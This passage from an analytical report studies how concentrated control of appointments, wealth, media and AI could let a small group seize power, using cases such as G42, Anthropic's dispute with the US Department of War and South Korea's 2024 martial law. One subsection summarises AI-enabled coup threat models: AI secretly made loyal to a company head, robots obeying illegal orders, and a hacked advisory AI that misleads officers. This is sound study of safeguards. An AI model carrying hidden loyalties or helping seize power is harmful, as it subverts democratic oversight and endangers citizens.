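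G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has even closer ties to its government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the president. Mubadala, a state investment fund, is a shareholder. Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024 and received a board seat, so an outside investor could object to the company's decisions. But a ruler who wanted to use G42's systems for surveillance would not need to persuade an independent owner, because the chairman already helps run the security services.

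G42 and the security services have the same chief, which is an extreme case of the overlap that can shrink the smallest group able to seize power. If they had different chiefs, a plotter might need two people instead of one.

Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, a fund that has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Those investments give Abu Dhabi a claim on profits and perhaps some influence, but not the power to choose either company's directors. A list of shareholders could easily overstate the fund's power at these companies, and a list of state-owned firms would omit its investments.

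### Anthropic and the US Department of War

A private company can refuse a government's terms for using its technology, as Anthropic did in early 2026. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still refused.

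President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* recounts that Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws. He also announced that no military contractor could do business with it. This threatened Anthropic's compute as well as its sales, because Amazon and Google are military contractors. If the two companies had obeyed the broadest reading of the announcement, the government could have shut down much of Anthropic without seizing any shares.

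Both companies kept working with Anthropic, and in April they signed agreements to supply it with much more compute. Anthropic also sued, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a decision of 27 August 2026 in which a federal court in California ruled that the department's designation was unlawful retaliation. Anthropic's refusal therefore depended on its own leaders, on judges willing to rule against the government, and on suppliers willing to keep working with a company that the defense secretary had publicly attacked. Mikhail Khodorkovsky had no such protection from judges or business partners in Russia.

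OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the talks with Anthropic breaking down, although it said its contract contained similar limits. The department could turn to another supplier if one refused, just as Vladimiro Montesinos could bribe another member of Peru's Congress if one turned him down. A single company's refusal would be a serious obstacle only if its competitors also refused or had much weaker models.

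A leader planning an incumbent takeover might ask for the same things the department did, particularly the ability to watch citizens without relying on many officials. The department was not trying to seize power, however, and governments often argue with contractors about terms. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". They list using policy, force or coercion to take control of AI systems as one way an actor could suddenly gain access that others lack.

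### What counts as domestic

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because it is an American company with American suppliers. The defence minister of a small country would have much less influence over the company, even if that country's whole government relied on Claude.

The usual measures work badly for a country with no company that builds advanced models. It has no domestic owners' shares to square, so its HHI is zero, the same as for a market with countless tiny owners. Total dependence on foreign companies would therefore look like perfect competition. Suppose the government buys 70 per cent of its AI services from one American company and 30 per cent from another. Using the suppliers' shares instead of domestic owners' shares gives an HHI of 4,900 + 900 = 5,800, or an effective number of 1.7 suppliers.

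Even for the United States, the choice of market changes the result. If the seven companies named in the ownership table, all American, made up the whole market, its HHI would be about 2,065, compared with about 1,300 for the world. American authorities would call a market with the higher figure highly concentrated, though that figure is somewhat too high because it omits smaller American owners. But an American president can give orders to companies in the United States much more easily than to a Chinese one, so the world market is probably the wrong one for studying a takeover by an American incumbent.

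The location of the chips is also not enough to show who controls them. American companies build many data centres abroad, and Epoch AI's ownership figures do not record where the chips are. Soldiers could occupy a data centre in their own country, but its foreign owner might be able to lock them out remotely. The label "sovereign AI" does not establish who has control either. Nvidia uses it for projects that other governments support, which made up about 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects.

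To estimate how many people a seizure of power would require, it makes more sense to start with the AI systems that a country's army, ministries and media use. A supplier should count as domestic if the country's authorities can compel it to keep providing its service. A foreign company with valuable property and many employees in the country may meet this test, while a local company that only resells an American model may not. The count should still include foreign suppliers and note which government can give them orders.

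Dependence on a foreign AI company can hinder or help a plot to seize power. If a president wanted to use an American model against protesters, the company might cut off the service, and he could not replace its board. But if the company and the American government supported him, his own citizens would have little chance of stopping them. A measure that combined these possibilities into one number would hide the most important fact, which is whether the supplier is likely to support or oppose him.

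A government can avoid much of this dependence by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone copy and run it. The developer cannot take the model back, and if the government also owns enough chips, it can use the model without any AI company's agreement. However, open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. Data on the ownership of AI firms would not show that the government had become less dependent on them.

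### Two proposed indices

Researchers have proposed broader measures of power and vulnerability in the AI industry. The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, would measure the power that groups such as technology companies, governments, universities and civil society have over one another. It would treat power as a relationship because a company might have great power over its users but very little over the army.

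For each pair of actors, A and B, the index would record A's resources, the ways A can use them, and which parts of B's behaviour A can affect. It would also record how much A can change the probability of each response, what A loses by using its power, and what B loses by complying or refusing. In the Anthropic dispute, for example, the department's resources would include its contracts, and Hegseth's sanctions would be one way of using them. The cost to Anthropic of refusing would include lost sales and legal fees.

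That last entry would be especially useful for studying seizures of power. Ownership data can show that six companies would have to cooperate, but not that four of them could not realistically refuse. The index would also record a company's power over a government separately from the government's power over the company, which could avoid the confusion that affects measures of oligarchs' wealth.

However, the researchers have proposed only a framework and a way to complete it, in which experts would answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires until their answers stabilized. Nobody has yet chosen the indicators, collected the data or produced a score. The groups are also too broad for counting potential plotters, since one entry for the whole technology sector would not distinguish an industry run by one person from one run by fifty. The researchers suggest that the final version could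 give each important company its own entry, which would help, but they do not propose scores for individual countries.

The Artificial Intelligence Industrial Vulnerability Index does have a score. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, asked how easily shortages could stop companies from building advanced models. They assumed that production needs five inputs and that plenty of one cannot make up for a complete lack of another. Each input has a vulnerability V between 0 and 1 and a weight α, and the weights add up to 1:

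Index = 1 − (1 − V₁)^α₁ × (1 − V₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^α₅

| Input | Vulnerability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.854 | 0.40 |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.30 |
| Capital | 0.525 | 0.15 |
| Talent | 0.537 | 0.10 |
| Data | 0.293 | 0.05 |

Pirrone and colleagues report a result of 0.82, which they call extreme vulnerability, and a result of 0.55 with equal weights throughout. The published inputs give about 0.81 and 0.59, so the paper probably contains a small error, but the weights change the result substantially in either version.

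The index is also very sensitive to doubtful data. The energy score includes an estimate of how quickly chips are becoming more efficient, in which the researchers have little confidence. When they left that estimate out, the energy score rose to 1, and so did the whole index, which is its maximum, whatever the values of the other four inputs. This happens because the terms are multiplied together, and a single zero makes the product zero. Multiplication is a reasonable way to describe a factory that cannot run without electricity, but it means that one bad estimate can determine the result.

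Some of the inputs do measure concentration. The compute score, for instance, uses Nvidia's 86 per cent share of the AI chip market and Taiwan's 92 per cent share of the most advanced chip-making capacity. These figures show where a blockade or an export ban could do the most damage, but not who could direct the chips already in American data centres or order an AI company to help the president. A better electricity supply would lower the index even if one person had just bought every leading developer.

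## Which kinds of concentration reduce the need for cooperation

A president who appoints every general, a billionaire with a tenth of the country's wealth and a founder who can outvote an AI firm's other shareholders all hold concentrated resources. Only some of these resources would let their holders seize power with fewer helpers. The effect depends on whether the resource replaces people or only pays or persuades them, whether its holder can use it without anyone else's consent, and whether the same people hold several resources.

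Replacing people with machines matters because a bribed soldier can still refuse at the last moment or talk to a journalist. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with a 2 per cent chance of refusing or leaking. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Bribes that cut each person's chance of refusing or leaking to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 61 per cent. Replacing 90 of the plotters with machines would raise it from 13 to 82 per cent, even if the remaining ten each still had a 2 per cent chance of refusing or leaking.

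Consent matters because many resources are useful only while other people cooperate. A fortune is little help to a plotter if the government can freeze his accounts. Overlap in who controls these resources also matters, since it leaves a plotter with fewer people to recruit.

| Resource | Does it replace people? | Whose consent does its holder still need? | Who often holds other resources too? |
|---|---|---|---|
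| Senior appointments | No, it changes who gives the orders | Subordinates who carry out the orders | Presidents who command both army and police |
| Wealth | Mostly no, it pays people | Officials and courts that protect property | Rulers with hidden fortunes, owners of news outlets |
| News media | No, it persuades people or keeps them uninformed | Journalists, technicians and any rival outlets | Governments, and families with other businesses |
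| AI systems | Already for some office work, perhaps later for soldiers and officials | Staff, chip owners and the state | Founders who also control social media platforms |

### Loyal generals and reluctant colonels

A leader who controls appointments can remove likely objectors from the top of an organisation, but he still depends on colonels, pilots and police officers several ranks below the people he chose. South Korea's declaration of martial law in December 2024 is a good test of how much this dependence matters, because President Yoon Suk Yeol had prepared for it partly by choosing its commanders.

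According to GIGA Focus Asia (2025), a policy briefing from a German research institute, Yoon gave key posts in the army, the police, the prosecutors' office and the intelligence service to alumni of his old high school. Planning for martial law may have begun as early as March 2024, and commanders of the units involved met secretly with the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and occasionally with Yoon. From July, opposition legislators challenged Yoon's choices for defence minister and for important commands, and publicly asked whether he was preparing to declare martial law. The index of personal rule for democracies leaves out military appointments, so it would have missed these warning signs.

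Wang (2025) notes in a newspaper column, *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, that Kim had promoted his juniors from the military academy to three-star general and given them the main tasks. The appointments worked at the top, where these generals tried to carry out most of Yoon's orders. Yoon also phoned the national police chief six times that night and told the special forces to break down the Assembly's doors and drag people out before enough legislators had arrived to vote, according to the Constitutional Court verdict translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

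The orders began to fail lower in the chain of command. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several people who delayed or refused, most of them well below the rank of general.

| Who | What the plotters wanted | What he or she did |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Permission for helicopters to cross Seoul's airspace | Refused three times because the request did not explain the purpose |
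| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Troops to remove legislators | Told his troops to wait and not to cross the bridge to the Assembly's island |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other legal officers | A search of the election commission's servers | Objected that it would be illegal |
| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young | The 1st Corps to set up a joint situation room with the police | Advised that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
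| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | A blockade of the Assembly and the arrest of legislators | Sent police but did not help with arrests |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy intelligence chief | Help with finding and arresting people | Did not carry out the order |

The refusals over airspace delayed the plotters by about 40 minutes. Yoon declared martial law at 22:27, the helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, and legislators voted to lift the decree at 01:02. South Korea's constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members lift martial law, so they needed 151 votes and had 190. The vote would have failed if the troops had kept out another 40 of those legislators.

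Soldiers did take the election commission that night. They restricted access to its headquarters, confiscated the phones of the staff on duty and recorded its computer systems. The same president and many of the same generals were behind this operation and the one at the Assembly. But few people were at the commission to obstruct the soldiers, whereas thousands of citizens had come to the Assembly and many physically confronted the troops.

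The sources disagree about who did most to stop Yoon's attempt. GIGA Focus Asia credits the opposition parties and civil society, and argues that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded because so many core military leaders were loyal to Yoon. Wang thinks the attempt would probably have worked if the field commanders had not stalled. The Constitutional Court credited both public resistance and the passivity of soldiers and police. The court's view seems the most plausible, because the two reinforced each other. The delay gave citizens time to gather, and the crowd made it harder for soldiers to clear the building without hurting someone.

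Wang suggests that the generals felt loyal to the man who had advanced their careers, while the field commanders, none of whom had attended the academy, did not. This fits the idea that control of appointments has less effect a few ranks down, but the comparison covers only a few officers. The generals also had more to lose by admitting in court what Yoon had told them to do.

Yoon did have one loyal armed organisation, the Presidential Security Service, but this small guard could only delay his arrest for weeks, not run the country. After the Assembly impeached him on 14 December, hundreds of its agents protected him in his residence and stopped a first attempt to arrest him. Investigators did not take him into custody until 15 January. Kim reports that in July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included this use of the agents.

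### Coups as coordination problems

Yoon's officers had to judge whether his orders were lawful and whether others would obey them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that such guesses about what others will do largely decide whether a coup succeeds. He draws on data from 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

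Singh compares a coup to a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with two more familiar views, that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins. Most officers want to avoid fighting their own army, and ending up on the losing side is very dangerous for them.

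A simple calculation shows how this can outweigh an officer's opinions. Let p be the chance he gives the coup of succeeding. Joining a coup that fails would cost him j, and resisting one that succeeds would cost him r. If he cares only about these costs, he joins when his expected cost from joining, (1 − p)j, is smaller than his expected cost from resisting, pr. That happens when:

p > j / (j + r)

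If joining a failed coup would be three times as bad for an officer as resisting a successful one, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 75 per cent chance of succeeding, whatever he thinks of the government. Because every other officer is making a similar guess, the coup's chances depend partly on what they all believe those chances to be.

Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described two methods from Singh's book. In one, plotters capture radio stations and announce that the senior generals support them. In the other, they call the army's top officers to a meeting, say that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each officer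 has a new reason to think that the others support the coup.

A minority of the army can be enough to seize power. Davidson gave the example of a plotter with a tenth of the army who seizes the main buildings and frightens key commanders into silence. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but they cannot safely find out how many of their colleagues agree. The size of the smallest group that could seize power therefore depends on what people believe about each other's loyalties, as well as on how many troops each general commands.

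Singh found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. This supports his account, since a claim to have the army's backing is more believable from a general than from a sergeant. But generals also command more troops, so the same pattern would appear if coups were decided by fighting strength.

There is also some support for seeing a coup as an election. A historian quoted in War on the Rocks called the July 1944 plot against Hitler Nazi Germany's last ballot, held only among the generals, nearly all of whom chose Hitler. Singh rejects this approach, and even this example is ambiguous. The plot fell apart as news spread that Hitler had survived the bomb, so some generals may have been choosing the likely winner rather than the leader they preferred. Civilians can also affect soldiers' guesses about who will win, whether they turn out to support a coup or to oppose it. The Baker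 Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug — It's a Feature* reports that recent coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Guinea had significant civilian support, and that such support has long been common.

In South Korea the crowd was angry, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, had livestreamed his rush to the Assembly and called on citizens to defend it. An officer who watched the stream could see that Yoon's attempt was not going smoothly. Some officers may have stalled because they expected Yoon to lose, then claimed in court that they had acted on principle. Colonel Kim's first refusal is harder to explain that way, because it came at 22:46, 19 minutes after the declaration, when nobody could have known how the night would end.

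In Davidson's example, plotters have already seized the capital's main buildings, so soldiers who wait to see what happens help them. Yoon needed people to act quickly because the constitution let the Assembly end martial law with a single vote, so soldiers who stalled helped the legislators instead. Someone assessing a country's vulnerability should ask which side would benefit if most soldiers did nothing.

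Yoon might have got more cooperation if the emergency had looked real. A real clash with North Korea could have persuaded many soldiers that the orders were lawful and that their colleagues would follow them. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on 4 December the court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 on charges that he had sent drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

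South Korea's government plans to give soldiers a legal basis for challenging clearly questionable orders. Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* reports that the defence ministry may include orders connected with an illegal declaration of martial law among those that soldiers could refuse. Such a law would make refusing less risky. Its more important effect might be that every officer would know the others had the same protection.

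### What money and media add

Wealth can make people more willing to help, but it usually doesn't reduce the number of people needed. A rich plotter can pay a battalion's officers, but he still has to trust every one of them. He also needs the state to leave his fortune alone, which Russia's oligarchs could not count on. Even then, much of the value of his money comes from buying control of something else, such as a party or a newspaper.

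Singh's account explains why media control can reduce the number of soldiers a plotter needs, although it does not replace them. If the only broadcasts say that the army is united behind the new leader, each officer who has doubts will assume he is alone. Citizens deciding whether to protest face the same problem.

A media owner's advantage depends on people having no other way to find out what is going on. Peru's bribed television channels could not keep a scandal quiet once a tiny cable channel had shown it. In South Korea, the martial law operation's targets included the building of Ddanzi Ilbo, an online outlet that supports the opposition, but Lee needed only a phone and a streaming service to call people to the Assembly. *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* lists a free press and open access to information among the lessons of that night. If one company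 had controlled every large streaming platform and agreed to cut Lee off, far fewer people might have come in time.

When one person controls two resources, each becomes more useful. A president who owns a broadcaster can announce an emergency decree on it without persuading another owner, and can pay loyal journalists from the state budget.

### Replacing staff with AI

A leader who controls appointments, money and media still needs people to do the work, and they can refuse. AI could eventually do much of that work. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the most detailed argument about this danger in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They think AI could help a small group seize power in three main ways.

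The most direct way to reduce the need for cooperation is for a leader to replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Nobody needs to intend a coup when such systems are introduced. Davidson and his co-authors imagine an army that buys robots in a hurry during an international crisis. Its officials train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey.

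An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might tell the company's internal systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and have each generation pass this loyalty on. If an army later bought weapons designed or run by these systems, part of its forces would be secretly loyal to him. Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent of the forces could be enough if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

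A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. They could use it to take over military systems, build weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre their political opponents.

How exclusive this access becomes depends on concentration both across AI projects and within them. The number of leading projects could shrink because training costs keep rising, because a government merges the projects, or because one project automates its own research first and leaves the others behind. Within a project, executives might restrict the strongest systems for security reasons and then replace the researchers who used to work with them.

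When there are fewer projects, fewer outsiders have the technical ability to notice or resist a plot. When fewer people inside a project have access, a plotter needs fewer colleagues to help or keep quiet. Market shares measure only the number and size of the projects. Five developers of equal size have an HHI of 2,000 whether a thousand people at each can use its best model or only the chief executive can. The second case would be much more dangerous, because a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023 works only while the company needs its staff.

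Forethought says all three dangers depend on AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. The report is mainly about systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and about robots that can fully replace soldiers. Loyal AI staff and hidden loyalties also require governments and armies to deploy these systems widely. At the time, the researchers thought giving a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover.

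Part of the argument about exclusive access is now less hypothetical. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It initially limited access to its own staff, some customers and partners who used the model for defence. This shows that a company can have a powerful hacking tool that most governments lack. But Anthropic also shared the model with organisations that defend important computer systems, which is the kind of sharing that Davidson and his co-authors recommend. The claims about robot soldiers are still about the future, since no army has replaced most of its troops with machines.

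Stead and Hobbs have since developed the argument, pointing out that ordinary people have some political influence because rulers need their labour, military service and cooperation in government. Automation could reduce all three needs at once. Davidson recounted in the AXRP interview that a military government in Ghana returned power to civilians after widespread dissatisfaction, because the country could not function without people's cooperation. A junta with capable enough AI might not need that cooperation.

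*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues against expecting AI to give rulers easy control. A system that predicts who is a threat needs a cut-off, and every cut-off produces mistakes. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are plotting against the ruler. A low cut-off might catch 950 of them but also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, giving about 100,000 innocent people a new reason to hate the government. A higher cut-off might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 500 plotters. The article argues that rulers swing between the two, as China's have done by repeatedly tightening control and then abruptly loosening it.

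This is a good objection to the idea that surveillance can replace a ruler's informers and loyal officials without creating new risks. More accurate systems would make fewer mistakes, but because plotters are rare, even a system with a small error rate would flag many innocent people. The objection applies less to robot soldiers, which can obey orders without predicting anyone's loyalty. The backlash would also matter less to a ruler who no longer needed the work or taxes of the people he had angered.

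A better reason for hope is that developers can design AI systems to refuse orders. Forethought recommends training them to follow the law, and wants autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a leader insists they are legal. Colonel Kim held up the helicopters by asking about the purpose of the flight. An automated air-traffic system could require the same information for every flight, and it would have no career that a leader could threaten. But Davidson noted that current American law might allow military robots that simply obey the president. Whether automation removes or strengthens this check would then depend on a few training decisions, which a leader could try to influence years in advance.

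AI could also help a plotter without replacing any soldiers. The report describes a hypothetical army whose officers mostly ask the same AI system for strategic advice. Someone who hacked that system could make it tell all of them, at the same time, that the coup already had broad support. This would be a much better way to "make a fact" than capturing a radio station, because each officer would think he was getting private advice from a source he trusted.

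### Powerful rivals as a check

A few powerful rivals may restrain one another better than many weak actors can, which is a serious argument against treating all concentration as dangerous. A shopkeeper who opposes a coup has little effect on it and risks severe punishment, so he has good reason to leave the resistance to others. The head of a rival security service has a lot to lose if the coup succeeds and has the means to stop it. A few rivals can also watch each other closely and agree on a response much faster than ten thousand shopkeepers can.

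Rulers have long used this logic when they divide armed force among several organisations, which political scientists call counterbalancing. Forethought applies similar reasoning to AI. It recommends that armies buy systems from several independent providers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of those systems to stage a coup.

Whether a few rivals are better depends on how many of them the plotter needs. Suppose there are either three strong rivals, each with an 80 per cent chance of refusing to help, or fifty weak actors, each with a 5 per cent chance. If they decide independently, the chances of stopping the plot are:

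| | Three strong rivals | Fifty weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| The plotter needs all of them | 99.2% | 92.3% |
| The plotter needs only one of them | 51.2% | Almost zero |

The strong rivals stop the plot more often in both cases, but they are a reliable check only when the plotter needs all of them. The plotters in Peru needed all the television owners, but a plotter usually doesn't need any single AI supplier, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War showed. The comparison also assumes that a powerful actor is much more likely to refuse. If each of the three rivals had the same 5 per cent chance of refusing as the weak actors, they would stop only 14 per cent of plots that needed all of them.

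Rivals may not decide independently. Three companies that depend on the same government contracts may all give in to the same threat. Suppose a plot needs all three, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance of stopping the plot is 99.2 per cent if they decide independently, but 80 per cent if they always make the same choice. Rivals could also make a deal with the plotter, which is easier to arrange among three people than among fifty. Russia's leading bankers were competitors, but several of them united behind Boris Yeltsin in 1996.

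*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models how civilians could lose control of a state's AI infrastructure, argues that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every way of restoring legitimate control. Suppose a country has three such ways: a court order that the police enforce, a vote in parliament that broadcasters report, and an order from the defence minister that the army carries out. Each fails if any essential participant fails. If the three have no participants in common, a plotter must control or disable at least one participant in each. But if the police, broadcasters and army all rely on one cloud company, control of that company might be enough. Counting rival institutions would not reveal this, because the country would still have an independent court, a parliament and an army.

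The check can also fail because one rival pulls ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI makes growth accelerate, a small early lead can become proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same path. Under ordinary exponential growth, if two countries double their output every year and one is a year ahead, it always produces twice as much as the other. But if output is proportional to 1/x, where x is the number of years until the curve would reach infinity, the same one-year lead becomes proportionally larger over time. The leader produces 10 per cent more than its rival when it has ten years left, twice as much when it has one year left, and eleven times as much when it has a tenth of a year left.

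No real economy could follow this curve to its end, and the rival might catch up by copying or stealing the technology. But before that happens, the leader could use its lead to buy up scarce chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their computers. The rival would therefore have to act while the gap was still small, which may be before anyone can tell that the leader intends to seize power.

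## Combining the measures in a country score

Averaging all these measures on one scale can hide differences between countries in how easily a small group could seize power. A country where fifteen people share the main resources can have the same average as one where only five do.

### Two invented countries

In two hypothetical countries, the news media, finance and the computing power for AI each have five owners with 20 per cent each. Every sector's HHI is 5 × 20² = 2,000, so the average is 2,000 in both countries.

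Suppose a plot needs more than half of each resource, which takes three of its five owners. In the first country, all fifteen owners are different people, so the plot needs at least nine people. In the second, the same five people own all three resources, so any three of them are enough.

Most real countries would probably fall somewhere in between. If k people own a fifth of all three resources and every other owner has a share of only one, the smallest group for k up to 3 is:

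k + 3(3 − k) = 9 − 2k

Each of the first three people with a share of everything therefore reduces the group by two people. A fourth or fifth such person doesn't reduce it further, but gives a plotter more people to choose from.

The general rule needs a list of people and their shares. Let sᵢⱼ be person i's share of resource j, and let qⱼ be the share of that resource that the plot requires. The smallest sufficient group is the smallest set of people, G, that satisfies:

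sum of sᵢⱼ over everyone in G ≥ qⱼ, for every necessary resource j

Mathematicians call this a covering problem, because the group has to cover every requirement. Picking the largest owner of each resource does not always give the smallest group. Suppose a plot needs a third of the media and a third of finance. One person has half of the media, another has half of finance, and a third person has 35 per cent of each. Picking the largest owners gives a group of two, but the third person could carry out the plot alone.

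The answer also depends heavily on the thresholds, and researchers rarely have good evidence for them. The table shows how the smallest group changes in the two invented countries.

| Share needed of each resource | Owners needed per resource | Group if all fifteen owners differ | Group if the same five own everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A quarter | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| More than half | 3 | 9 | 3 |
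| Two-thirds | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Nine-tenths | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The HHI is 2,000 in every row. The group size can also jump when the threshold changes slightly. In the first country, raising the threshold from 60 to 61 per cent increases the group size from nine to twelve, so a researcher should report results for several thresholds.

Thresholds can also differ between resources. One media owner may be enough to broadcast an announcement, while hiding a scandal may require all five. If the plot still needs more than half of finance and computing power, the smallest group in the first country has seven members for the announcement and eleven for the cover-up. In the second country, it has three for the announcement and five for the cover-up.

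Some resources can substitute for each other. If plotters could hold the capital with either soldiers or robots, a researcher should calculate the smallest group that could do it each way and keep the lower number. Treating both as required would make a country look safer after it bought robots.

### Unity and obedience

These numbers are minimums because they assume that the group's members act together and that their subordinates obey, unlike South Korea's colonels.

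A researcher could allow for disobedience by multiplying each owner's share by the fraction of the organisation likely to obey, though that fraction would usually be a guess. If it is 80 per cent, an owner with 20 per cent of a resource can deliver only 16 per cent. Three such owners can deliver 48 per cent, so a majority takes four. The smallest groups then grow from nine to twelve and from three to four.

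The size of the group is also a poor guide to the chance that enough people will agree. Suppose each owner has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join, independently of the others. The chance that at least three out of five are willing is about one in 117. Three willing owners are enough for the plot in the second country, but the plot in the first needs three out of five in each of the media, finance and computing power, which has a chance of about one in 1.6 million.

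The true gap is probably much smaller, because all fifteen owners might give in to the same threat.

### The CORDA pilot index

The 2026 pilot index from CORDA, which describes itself as a group of students, estimates how vulnerable 27 countries are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. It uses 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the health of democracy, sorted into five "drivers": economic inequality, the information environment, elite defection, state capacity and polarisation. A higher score means less vulnerability. Denmark scores highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6.

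The top ten are all liberal democracies, partly because CORDA included the 88 general indicators so that a dictatorship would score worse than a democracy with the same AI capabilities. CORDA reasoned that even fairly weak AI could be dangerous where power is already easy to concentrate. That may be true, but including these indicators makes the scores hard to interpret. China's score is low partly because China is already a dictatorship, which does little to show which democracies are in danger.

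CORDA's ranking changed little in tests of other ways to fill gaps, rescale indicators and weight them, but it changed more with the choice of average. CORDA uses the arithmetic mean of the five drivers. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, lowers a country's score more for one weak driver. Switching to it moves New Zealand from 10th to 19th because of its relatively low score for polarisation.

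For example, a hypothetical country with driver scores of 80, 80, 80, 80 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a geometric mean of about 66. A country that scores 68 on every driver has a mean of 68 either way, so it ranks below the first country by arithmetic mean and above it by geometric mean.

Neither average suits seizures of power well, because a plot that needs several resources can fail for lack of one, however easily the plotters could get the rest. The country's safety then depends mostly on its strongest protection, but a geometric mean of safety scores gives extra weight to the weakest. Multiplying vulnerability scores would fit better, because a zero for any necessary resource would make the product zero.

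CORDA also counts fragmentation among elites as a danger, whereas the covering calculation treats a country as safer when it has more separate owners. CORDA's elite driver concerns the danger that AI will let a few winners accumulate most of the capital and break up the arrangements through which elites have shared power. Either view can be right, because Kim Il-sung's rivals belonged to factions that could not unite against him, but a plotter who needs every faction has more people to persuade.

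CORDA's description of the index mentions no measure of personal rule, media ownership, or control over AI firms and their computing power. It also doesn't mention measuring whether the same people hold several of these kinds of power. CORDA acknowledges that the index also does not cover the use of AI inside the executive branch, where AI could replace officials who might refuse an order. The pilot is a useful test of how much design choices matter, but it could not distinguish between the two invented countries.

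### One score or two

Personal rule seems to make coups less likely and incumbent takeovers more likely. A single score that counted it as either a danger or a protection would therefore probably be wrong about one of the two.

The simplest solution is to publish two scores. Suppose one country scores 80 for its risk of a takeover by its president and 20 for its risk of a coup, and another scores 20 and 80. Both average 50, although the first needs stronger limits on its president and the second needs a more reliable army. Publishing only the higher score would show that both countries are at high risk, but not which kind of risk each one faces.

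Publishing separate scores instead of a single number has respectable precedent. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes measures of many aspects of democracy in 174 countries, built from 155 indicators, with no overall index. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues list reducing power to a single number among the common mistakes in measuring it, along with reducing it to resources such as money. However, two scores are harder to explain than one, and journalists may average them anyway.

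Even a separate coup score should not simply fall as personalism rises. Chin, Escribà-Folch and colleagues (2022), in *Reshaping the Threat Environment*, studied autocracies between 1946 and 2010. Where personalism was low, elites tended to use coups that replaced the leader but kept the regime. At middle levels they tended to use coups that changed the regime, and at high levels they relied more on assassination. A leader with a very low coup score might therefore still be in great danger of assassination, and his death could leave no one able to control the army.

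Selectorate theory also gives a reason to expect a curved relationship between coalition size and coup risk. *Coups* (2025), which extends the theory, argues that coups are most likely when the winning coalition is close to the size that benefits its members least, which is small or intermediate. A researcher could allow for this by scoring ranges of coalition size separately, but would need data on many more coups to estimate the risk in each range reliably.

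Separating the scores also hides how one danger can lead to the other. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader who expects a coup may shrink his coalition to prevent it. A high coup score this year could therefore be a warning of a takeover next year, so it would make sense to test whether each score predicts later changes in the other.

If funding allowed only one score for democracies, the takeover score would probably be the better choice. *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* argues that most new autocracies this century arose because elected leaders dismantled democracy. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that leaders who extend their rule through a self-coup tend to stay in power longer than leaders installed by a coup.

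### Personalism scores without a common scale

CORDA's method of rescaling, which sets an indicator's lowest value to the bottom of the scale and its highest to the top, would not make the personalism indices for democracies and dictatorships comparable. Scores for elected leaders run from about −2.5 to 3, so the rescaled score would be:

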